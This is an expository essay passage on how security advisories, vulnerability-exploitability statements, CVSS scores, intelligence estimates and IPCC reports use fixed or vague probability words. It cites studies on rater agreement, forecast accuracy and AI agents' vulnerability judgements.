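- **Vulnerable code not present.** The library is there but the flawed part is missing, for instance because the compiler stripped it out.
- **Vulnerable code not in execute path.** The product contains the flawed code but never runs it.
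- **Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary.** The product runs the code, but an attacker can't feed it the input that triggers the flaw.
- **Inline mitigations already exist.** An attacker can feed it that input, but a built-in protection blocks the attack, and neither the attacker nor the user can turn that protection off.

An outsider can often check whether a library is missing by looking through the product's files. CISA writes that the last two reasons require an expert analysis of how the code is structured.

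Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory. The web server nginx 1.4.7 used a flawed version of OpenSSL to handle encrypted connections, so anyone who could connect could trigger the flaw. A hypothetical lottery program might ship with the same version but use it only to generate random numbers. The library and the flawed code would both be present, which rules out the first two reasons. But the random-number function never calls the flawed code, so the supplier could write “not affected” and give “vulnerable code not in execute path” as the reason.

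That statement can go out of date without anyone editing it. If the next version of the lottery program accepts encrypted connections, the flawed code will run. CISA also warns suppliers not to assume that a program follows a single path, since an attacker may be able to divert it. It treats attacks that combine several flaws, some of them still unknown, as out of scope.

The database MongoDB 8.2.6 is a harder case. It includes a flawed version of Brotli, a compression library, but its default settings don't select Brotli for network messages. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) counts MongoDB as not affected on the basis of those defaults. However, CISA's third reason requires that the code can never run, and the fifth requires a protection that users can't reconfigure. If an administrator could switch Brotli on, an honest supplier would have to use the free-text explanation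 and name the setting.

### Who checks the reason

CISA describes the justifications in Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statements as assertions, which customers may or may not accept, and writes that accuracy “largely relies on the identity” of the author. A digital signature can prove who wrote a statement but not that it is true. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) says that whether to issue one is a “business decision” for most suppliers, so they can choose which flaws to discuss.

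Customers' software can use these statuses to end discussion automatically, although CISA did not intend them for that purpose. DefectDojo, a program for managing security alerts, marks an alert as a false positive when the supplier's reason is that the product never runs the vulnerable code. If a supplier writes “not affected” without the required reason, the program still sets the alert aside as out of scope and notes the missing reason in the description.

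*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard this judgement is, using 75 cases in which a well-known open-source project used a library with a publicly known flaw. Human experts found that 53 of the projects (71%) were not affected, and in 38 of those the project never reached the flawed code. When five annotators first labelled the same 15 cases independently, their agreement was 0.667, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each case took about half an hour.

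Shi and colleagues then gave the cases to AI agents. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 88%, while always answering “not affected” would have scored 71%. The models' published error rates imply that “not affected” was stronger evidence when it came from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 applied the label to about 96% of the unaffected projects and 27% of the affected ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. For Claude Opus 4.6 the shares were about 89% and 12%, a ratio of 7.3. There were only 22 affected projects, so the gap between the models may be partly luck. Still, a customer should ask how often a supplier misses affected products, since this may not be clear from overall accuracy.

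Agents did worse on the 54 C and C++ cases that Barsch and colleagues assembled. Balanced accuracy, which gives each type of answer equal weight, ranged from 56% to 67% for agents working alone. Many of the errors were false alarms about libraries with no known flaw. Barsch and colleagues also note that an agent that concludes “not affected” after careful reasoning looks the same as one that gave up early. To address this, they log every file the agent opens and every command it runs, and have other agents check each claim against the log. With four such judges, the best agent reached 82%. A supplier could publish a similar record, which would be much stronger evidence than a code from a list.

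*Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven programs that generate VEX reports, using 48 containers (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run). The programs reported between 191 and 18,680 flaws. The two most similar programs shared 69% of the flaws that either one listed, and no flaw appeared on all seven lists. The programs agreed more when they consulted the same databases. These results are evidence about consistency, but two programs can agree and both be wrong. None of these studies measured how often suppliers' published statements are true.

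### “Known exploited” and “no evidence of exploitation”

CISA also keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber lists among the tools for deciding what to fix first. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and a clear remedy such as an update. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count as exploitation. Federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline.

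"Known exploited" is a strong claim because somebody must have seen an attack, and later events can't make it false. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is much weaker evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Attackers may be using the flaw unnoticed, or CISA may know of attacks but be waiting for a remedy before listing it.

Suppliers often write instead that they have “no evidence of exploitation”. What a reader can learn from this depends on how hard the supplier looked. Suppose there is a 20% chance that attackers have used a flaw. If the supplier ran a search that would have uncovered 90% of such attacks and found nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%:

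(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024.

If the search would have uncovered only 10% of them, the chance falls to 18%, and if nobody searched, it stays at 20%. The supplier can truthfully write the same sentence in all three cases, and a supplier that keeps no logs can always write it.

Anthropic managed to contact two organisations after its July search, and neither had noticed anything. The day before Anthropic contacted them, each could have written that it had no evidence of a breach. As with the 3/n bound for clean tests, readers need to know how many chances there were to find a problem. For an advisory, that means knowing which logs the supplier searched, for what dates and for what signs.

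The result also depends on the scanner. Churakova and colleagues' tests included eight containers that the public registry Docker Hub listed as having no known vulnerabilities. All seven scanners reported vulnerabilities in them, with totals from 1 to about 1,300. Some of these are probably false alarms, but a claim of “no known vulnerabilities” should name the scanner used.

### Whether trained people give the same score

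Advisories usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and a formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are labelled low, those up to 6.9 medium, those up to 8.9 high, and those from 9 critical. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity, not risk.

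*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested CVSS version 3.1 on 196 people who regularly score flaws and had 6.5 years' experience doing so on average. One of the four items each person rated was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which code that an attacker plants on a web page runs in every visitor's browser. A CVSS score depends partly on whether the attack requires “user interaction”. Visiting the page counts as interaction in the official examples, but only 58% of the participants rated it that way.

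Evaluators using CVSS also rate “scope”, meaning whether the damage spreads beyond what the flawed component controls. Suppose they agree on the other six ratings: an attacker can easily exploit the flaw over a network without an account, and the flaw slightly harms confidentiality and integrity but not availability. The formula then gives these scores.

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
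| Interaction required | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| No interaction required | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

The official answers lead to 6.1. A colleague who disagrees only about whether visiting a page is interaction will publish “high”.

Participants did especially badly on scope. They rated it for five flaws, and around 40% answered “changed” for each one, although that was correct for only two. The answer therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1. As a group, these professionals barely distinguished the two kinds of flaw, even though they were applying a word with a published definition.

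Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same items again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity word. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like noise than a change of mind about the flaws. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen types of flaw that cause disagreement, so people probably agree more on ordinary ones. But they also summarise an earlier experiment with flaws chosen mostly at random, in which 38% of ratings differed in severity from the official US database.

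More experienced participants followed the official guidance no better than others. Those who consulted it while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted to picking “physical” access arbitrarily to force a low score, because the honest answers gave a score that seemed too high. Most participants knew that scores were inconsistent but still found the system useful, partly because customers recognise it.

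FIRST has since released version 4.0, which drops the scope question and distinguishes passive from active user interaction. Those changes address the two worst problems in the example, but the experiment can't show whether evaluators now agree.

### Advisories on Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The results include a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind US standards. Several organisations had to tell the public quickly whether those standards were still secure.

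The most detailed answer is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. NIST (2026), which publishes the standards, issued a statement on 3 December. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) is a guide written for the security firm Trail of Bits. Press accounts included Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) and Dille and DiMolfetta's *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (2026). For these two, the table covers only the headline and summary line, which is all that many people read.

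| Source | Schemes named | Ruled out | Expected to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | That the attack is cheaper than older ones, “at present” | The attack, probably soon |
| NIST | None in its sentence of confidence | Nothing specific; it “remains confident” in its standards | Projections, which it wants experts to re-evaluate |
| Ryan | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA | A break of lattice-based cryptography | Raises the question of a practical attack |
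| Otto | “Two encryption standards” | Real-world risk to today's security, according to Anthropic | Nothing |
| Dille and DiMolfetta | None | A threat to current systems | The pace of the move to new cryptography |

CIRG's wording is careful because the result is easy to misread. The attack matters for how the required computation grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ n)². The new attack then takes far fewer steps at n = 4,096 (2²⁸⁸⁰ against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶) but far more at n = 256 (2¹²⁸⁰ against 2²⁵⁶). The real standards fix n at 256 and become stronger by adding more components of that size. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions.

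In the invented example, reducing the 20 to 2 would bring the new attack at n = 256 down to 2¹²⁸ steps, far fewer than the older attack needs. This is why CIRG calls its assessment "initial" and writes that the key question is whether improvements will reduce the work needed to break real systems. In the meantime, it advises users to continue the transition, choose the highest security level an application can support, and design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly.

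According to Otto's summary line, the research weakens the mathematics “only slightly”. That is a poor compromise between two accurate statements. In practice, the attack doesn't currently weaken the standards, because older attacks need fewer resources. In theory, the effect is large, since CIRG writes that security would grow “much more slowly than previously believed” if the standards were scaled up in a certain way. Dille and DiMolfetta raise questions about security in their headline and deny a threat to current systems in the line beneath it. Both are fair, but someone who sees only the headline will be more worried than someone who also reads the next line.

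NIST's statement is much harder to refute than CIRG's. If somebody published a more efficient attack on ML-KEM, CIRG's finding would be out of date, but NIST could say that it was still confident. NIST's one sentence may be enough for government departments that only need to know whether to keep adopting the standards, but they cannot tell from it how much the attack would have to improve to change NIST's mind.

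US agencies issued a vaguer warning in the same week. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting “some cryptographic systems currently in use”. The agencies wrote that these did not present an “immediate and widespread threat”. Strictly read, that denial allows for an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one later. The agencies may have had good reason not to name the systems, since that could help attackers, but an administrator can't tell from this wording which systems to replace first.

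CIRG was also careful with a negative finding. It wrote that Anthropic “said it found no improvement” in attacks on lattice systems using ordinary computers, which is a weaker claim than saying no better attack exists. It then asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, so that other cryptographers could judge how much evidence Anthropic's failure to find a better attack provides.

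## Fixed probability words in intelligence estimates

Like CIRG when it judged how soon somebody might improve the lattice attack, intelligence analysts regularly have to describe events that nobody can check yet. They use words such as “likely” and “almost certain”, and since the 1950s some of them have tried to give each word fixed odds. Researchers can test whether people who use such a vocabulary are accurate, because an event called “likely” eventually happens or fails to happen. It is much harder to test whether people are accurate when they call a system “secure” or “aligned”.

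### A “serious possibility” of invasion

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies told senior officials that an attack on Yugoslavia that year “should be considered a serious possibility”. A few days later, the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had approved the wording, what odds it meant. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

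Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. Kent found this even more troubling than the official's misreading. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them. The phrase had let people who disagreed about whether an invasion was likely approve the same sentence. A developer's staff could likewise approve “secure” with different claims in mind.

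Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, began a chart by attaching odds to eleven phrases, but soon saw that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands. They kept “possible” for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they forbade writers to modify it, which ruled out “serious possibility”. Used alone, the word let writers admit that they did not know, much as “under investigation” does in a software advisory.

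In the same year, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what chance out of 100 each of 41 expressions conveyed. The table compares the analysts' answers with Kent's chart.

| Expression | Kent's range | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | 90% | 99% |
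| Probable, probably | 63–87% | 75% | 90% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Not asked | |
| Probably not | 20–40% | 20% | 85% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Not asked | |
| Possibly | No odds | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | Not allowed | 60% | 49% |

Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of people came within ten points of the most common answer, and 16 of the 41 expressions passed. Analysts already agreed fairly well on "almost certainly" and "probably" without an enforced definition, so a rule would have added little. A rule would have helped more with "serious possibility", where the simplest remedy was to stop using the phrase. The survey may overstate agreement, since Wark suspected that many people who disliked numerical definitions had not returned the form.

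Kent's chart had no phrase for a 15% chance. It also used “probably not” for a 30% chance, which is alarmingly high if the event is a war. Kent admitted that the phrase would sound more negative than the writer intended.

Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary mainly because of his colleagues. He called his opponents “poets” and himself and his allies “mathematicians”. The poets believed that a writer could convey only a general sense of such uncertain matters, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer defines it. Enforcement was also difficult, because the heads of the CIA revised drafts by hand and nobody was going to tell them they couldn't use a word.

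Other specialists had meanwhile written strict vocabularies that conflicted with Kent's. Interpreters of aerial photographs used “possible” to mean what he meant by “probable”, and “probable” to mean what he meant by “almost certain”. Each list was clear by itself, but an official who received both kinds of report could easily misread them. A buyer who compares OpenAI's “High” with Anthropic's “low” could make a similar mistake.

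### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried replacing probability words with numbers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs the experiment from declassified files. In selected reports, analysts added a percentage to judgements, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, argued that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could intelligence analysts.

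The agency asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 (17%) replied. A majority of them liked the percentages, and few liked the letters. With so few replies, the survey was weak evidence of what readers in general thought, but in July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on every major judgement in its short reports, the Defense Intelligence Notices. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably continued in some form for another two years.

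Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why it ended. The deputy defence secretary who had pressed for it left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. An April 1977 study that interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for numerical scales. Some analysts had warned that percentages would make hunches seem more precise than they were. An analyst who wrote the reports also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track consistently whether its judgements came true. Without that record, the agency could not use the numbers to check its calibration.

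### The seven bands of ICD 203

US intelligence agencies now have a common scale for expressing likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. A report “must use” one of two sets of terms for likelihood.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
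| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may mix the two sets of terms only if they add a disclaimer that the terms mean the same. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level, such as “high confidence”, in the same sentence. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes how good a basis the analyst has for judging it. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Anthropic combined the two when it became less confident and raised a likelihood grade from “very low” to “low” risk.

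The scale goes no lower than 1%, which is sensible for foreign policy, where few analysts could defend a smaller figure. It would be little use for grading catastrophic risk from an AI model, because a chance of one in a thousand falls below the lowest band and a chance of one in 25 would count as "almost no chance".

Analysts can follow the directive without using the probability terms on its list. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues point to a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. It printed a seven-band scale of these terms for readers, but its key judgements used “we assess” and confidence levels instead. The CIA and FBI had “high confidence” that Russia's president wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had “moderate confidence”, but readers could not tell what probability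 any of the agencies had in mind. The analysts substituted one kind of term for another without intending to deceive, since confidence levels are legitimate terms for something other than probability.

It is hard to say how often analysts use the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The article also says that analysts often write “likely” and “unlikely”, which are both on the scale, so the author must mean that they write these words without consulting the definitions. A text search could not detect this. The article proposes four bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. However, ICD 203 requires that precision only at the two ends of its scale, and its “likely” band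 is 25 points wide.

Training has also been inconsistent. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that newly hired analysts at four military organisations received no training in the ICD 203 standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. The directive now requires annual training, and a December 2022 law (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires the head of each agency to report to Congress every year on whether all its analysts have completed it.

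### Scoring Canadian forecasts

Alan Barnes put Kent's idea into daily use in Canada, where he directed a division of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Privy Council Office. Each term on his list had a number, such as 10% for “very unlikely” and 90% for “almost certain”. The psychologist David Mandel wrote in Policy Options that analysts recorded the numbers but left them out of the reports they sent to readers. The numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. Barnes also kept track of what happened afterwards, which intelligence organisations rarely do.

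Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between March 2005 and December 2011. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. A finer measure of discrimination is how often the analysts gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The analysts scored 0.94, and senior analysts did better than junior ones.

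The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.058 for refinement and 0.016 for calibration error. Giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall, would have produced no calibration error but a score of 0.240. Nearly all the analysts' advantage therefore came from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

Where the analysts were miscalibrated, they were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that the best single correction was to raise the odds to the power of 2.2, which turns odds of 3 to 1 (75%) into about 11 to 1 (92%). This would have reduced the typical gap between stated and actual frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The result somewhat overstates the improvement, because Mandel and Barnes chose the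 adjustment using the same forecasts they then corrected.

Analysts were more underconfident in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel attributes this to pressure on analysts to get the important calls right. A company selling an AI model is under different pressure, because cautious wording may lose customers whom confident wording would attract. The analysts' underconfidence is therefore a poor guide to how developers would err with the same list of words.

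A sentence can also be vague even when its probability word has a fixed meaning. About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, typically because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. “Relations will probably worsen” is impossible to score even if everyone agrees that “probably” means 75%, and “the model is very unlikely to misbehave” has the same problem. Another 16% or so of forecasts used words such as “could” and “might”, to which the division assigned no number. The Brier score was still good when Mandel and Barnes put these cases back. It rose to 0.090 when they gave ambiguous outcomes intermediate values, and to 0.097 when they treated “could” and “might” as 50%.

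The division's questions may also have been easy. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, illustrate the problem with games of chance. The best possible forecaster of coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who correctly gives a one-in-13 chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is an ace will average a better score, 0.071, without being more skilful. (The paper prints 0.077, but the formula gives 0.071.)

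*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, addressed this objection with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could code 2,013. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The results did not support the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

### What a word costs in accuracy

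An analyst who has a number in mind but writes a word leaves out some information. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated analyst makes equal numbers of forecasts at 60%, 78% and 98%. One reader sees the numbers. A second sees ICD 203 terms and takes each to mean the middle of its band. For this reader, 60% and 78% both become “likely”, or 67.5%, and 98% becomes “almost certain”, or 97%. A third sees only “we assess”, takes it to mean more likely than not, and assumes 75% every time. The three readers' beliefs have the following Brier scores.

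| Analyst's forecast | Number | ICD 203 term | “We assess” |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.263 |
| 78% | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.173 |
| 98% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.073 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.169 |

Each loss is the square of the distance the forecast moved. Going from 60% to 67.5%, for instance, adds 0.075², or about 0.006. On average, the ICD 203 terms make the score 4% worse and “we assess” makes it 18% worse. Most of the loss from “we assess” comes from the 98% forecasts, because readers can't tell from the phrase how sure the analyst was.

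Rounding can also help. If only 65% of the events that the analyst put at 78% had happened, the analyst would have been overconfident. Replacing the number with “likely” would then improve the score for those forecasts from 0.244 to 0.228, because the word stands for a probability closer to 65%. Whether a vocabulary reduces accuracy therefore depends on how good the writer's numbers are.

Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, rounded each one to the middle of its probability band, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. “Superforecasters” are the top 2% of participants in each year.

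| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, as with confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as with “we assess” | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' average losses look very large partly because their scores were often close to zero, so a small loss is a large percentage. Their median loss with the ICD 203 bands was 1.7%. Friedman and colleagues rightly emphasise that the official terms consistently reduce accuracy, but for most forecasters the loss is too small to matter much. The case against using two or three bands is far stronger. ICD 203 does better than seven equal bands because its narrow bands at each end preserve the difference between 90% and 98%.

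These figures assume that readers take every word to mean exactly the middle of its band. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* found that readers do not all understand the US scale in the same way, so the true loss from using a word is probably greater than 0.7%. The forecasts also covered an average of only 76 days ahead, so the results may not hold for predictions about the next decade.

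### Objections to numbers

Many analysts would still rather not give numbers, even in private. Friedman and colleagues quote a common complaint from an intelligence textbook, that nobody can explain the difference between a six-in-ten and a seven-in-ten chance except as a stronger gut feeling. Their data partly contradict this, because rounding the forecasts made them less accurate, which would not have happened if such differences were only noise. But rounding to the ICD 203 bands reduced accuracy so little that, for an ordinary forecaster, the textbook is nearly right about differences within a band.

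Analysts also fear that officials will mistake a number for the result of a calculation. Words can mislead them just as badly. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy that the plan had “a fair chance”, which he took as favourable. The objection also applies only to numbers that readers see. Barnes's analysts kept theirs in the files, where they could still be used for scoring.

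A more philosophical objection is that every intelligence question is unique, so no probability can be right or wrong. If an analyst gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the loss doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the purpose is to assess the analyst over many questions, much as a poker player who misjudges the odds wins some hands but loses over time. Their reply works for an office that makes hundreds of forecasts, and would work for a developer that calls hundreds of test environments “isolated” and later learns which ones failed. It doesn't help with a grade of “very low” catastrophic risk, because there will be few such grades to compare and hopefully no catastrophe.

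Friedman and colleagues examined who gained most from finer probability scales. Once they had accounted for overall skill, practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability made a detectable difference, but education and scores on a test of mathematical fluency did not. This was close to a test of the idea, suggested by Kent's division of colleagues into poets and mathematicians, that some people cannot think in numbers at all.

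The last objection is that scoring estimates takes too much work. A CIA official once estimated that scoring nearly twenty years of them would mean reading at least 25,000 judgements. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could keep up if each assessed one judgement a day. But 25,000 over twenty years is 1,250 a year, so four people who take weekends off would fall slightly behind. Five would be enough, which is a small staff for an intelligence service.

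### Checking, feedback and the words themselves

A controlled vocabulary could improve accuracy in three ways. Fixed meanings let people check claims, the results give writers feedback, and having to choose a defined word may make writers think harder before they write.

There is strong evidence that fixed words make claims checkable, since Mandel and Barnes could score over 1,500 forecasts from a division whose readers saw only words. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest a rougher test that needs no numbers, which is to see whether events that analysts call “very likely” happen more often than those they call “likely”. However, most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021).

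There is also good evidence that people can learn to forecast better, though most of it comes from outside intelligence agencies. Friedman and colleagues cite many studies in which training and feedback improved people's probability judgements. In the tournament they studied, the organisers gave randomly selected participants an hour of training, which had a lasting effect on their Brier scores. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) report on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, and list this training and teamwork among the main predictors of accuracy. All these people answered in numbers from the start, so fixed words cannot explain their improvement.

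The evidence is weakest on whether a fixed vocabulary improves analysts' judgment. Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers after the fact instead of asking anyone to write with set words, so their study measures what is lost in rounding and could not have detected an improvement in the writer's thinking. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not keep consistent records of outcomes in the 1970s. Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts that already had numbers attached and did not compare them with the division's work before Barnes introduced his list, so his analysts may have been just as good without it. None of these studies compares the same analysts before and after they were required to use a fixed vocabulary.

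In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) make a similar complaint about analytic standards in general. They argue that agencies adopted these standards on the authority of respected insiders, without testing them systematically, and that some of the standards may make analysis worse.

Researchers could compare reports from the years before and after ICD 203, even though the older ones contain no numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a method in which several people read each vague phrase and write down the probability they think it conveys. Researchers then average the answers and score them against what happened. If the later reports scored better, it would still be hard to tell whether the fixed words were the cause, because agencies also changed their training and other standards. An agency planning a new scale could avoid much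 of this problem by introducing it in half of its offices, chosen at random, a year before the rest.

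## Fixed probability words in climate reports

The Canadian forecasts show that analysts who use fixed probability words can be accurate, but readers who have never seen the definitions may still misunderstand the words. Climate scientists face this problem on a larger scale because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has readers in many countries and languages. IPCC authors use a published list of probability words, and psychologists have tested whether readers understand the words as the list defines them.

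### The IPCC's two scales

The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

The other scale rates confidence from very low to very high. It combines the amount of evidence with how far experts agree, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC. Authors have to consider both, because research groups that all rely on the same few measurements could agree completely while having little evidence.

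One sentence in the IPCC's 2007 report states that the second half of the twentieth century was “very likely” the Northern Hemisphere's warmest half-century in the past 500 years and “likely” its warmest in at least the past 1,300. Using the table, a reader can tell that the authors put the first claim above 90% and the second above 66%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because the warmest half-century in 1,300 years must also be the warmest in the last 500. But the reader can't tell whether “very likely” means 91% or 98%. The sentence also gives no confidence level, so it doesn't show how much evidence the authors had.

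### What readers took the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on that report and asked them to estimate the probability the authors had meant. One group saw only the words, another could also click to open the IPCC's table, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each word.

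When the text gave only the words, readers' median estimate was 86% for “very likely”, 67% for “likely”, and 33% for both “unlikely” and “very unlikely”. A quarter of these readers took “very likely” to mean less than 70%. Printing numbers beside the words raised the medians for “very likely” and “likely” to 90% and 70%, and lowered those for “unlikely” and “very unlikely” to 24% and 17%. It also reduced the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. Most people who read “very unlikely” with a range below 10% beside it still gave an estimate above 10%.

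The wording of the test probably explains some of this. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough negative terms, and several became double negatives. In one, it is “very unlikely” that heat waves “will not continue to become more frequent”. Someone who missed the “not” could answer 90% even if they understood “very unlikely”.

Such mistakes can also distort an average. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported that the public's mean estimate for “very unlikely” was 41%. If 70% of readers answered 20% and the other 30% misread the sentence and answered 90%, the mean would be 41%, even though no reader thought the phrase meant 41%.

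Budescu's team then repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised almost 11,000 responses for the IPCC. One group had access to the IPCC's table, and the other saw the numbers beside every term. The last column of the table below shows how often a random number from 0 to 100 would fall in the official range.

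| Term | In range, table available | In range, numbers beside the word | In range, random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% | 33% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% | 10% |
| Average | 27% | 40% | 22% |

Readers with only the table available did barely better than random picks because they placed the terms too close to 50%, not because they were guessing. Most read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Numbers in the text helped most with the extreme words, roughly doubling the share of correct readings.

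Yet 60% of estimates were still outside the range when the numbers were in the sentence. A missing definition can hardly explain why a reader who sees “greater than 90%” answers 75%. Some readers probably didn't read carefully, and others may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'. An earlier American survey by Budescu's team supports the second explanation, since it found that people's interpretations of the terms were related to their ideology and beliefs about climate change. A buyer who distrusts an AI developer might discount a printed probability in the same way.

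### Fitting the definitions to the readers

If readers won't adopt the official meanings, the IPCC could redefine its terms to match what readers take them to mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues worked out such definitions using answers from about 350 Americans in the international survey who had stated what each term meant to them outside any sentence. They placed the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the probability that fitted both equally well. One version of this method gave the following list.

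| Term | IPCC | List built from usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |

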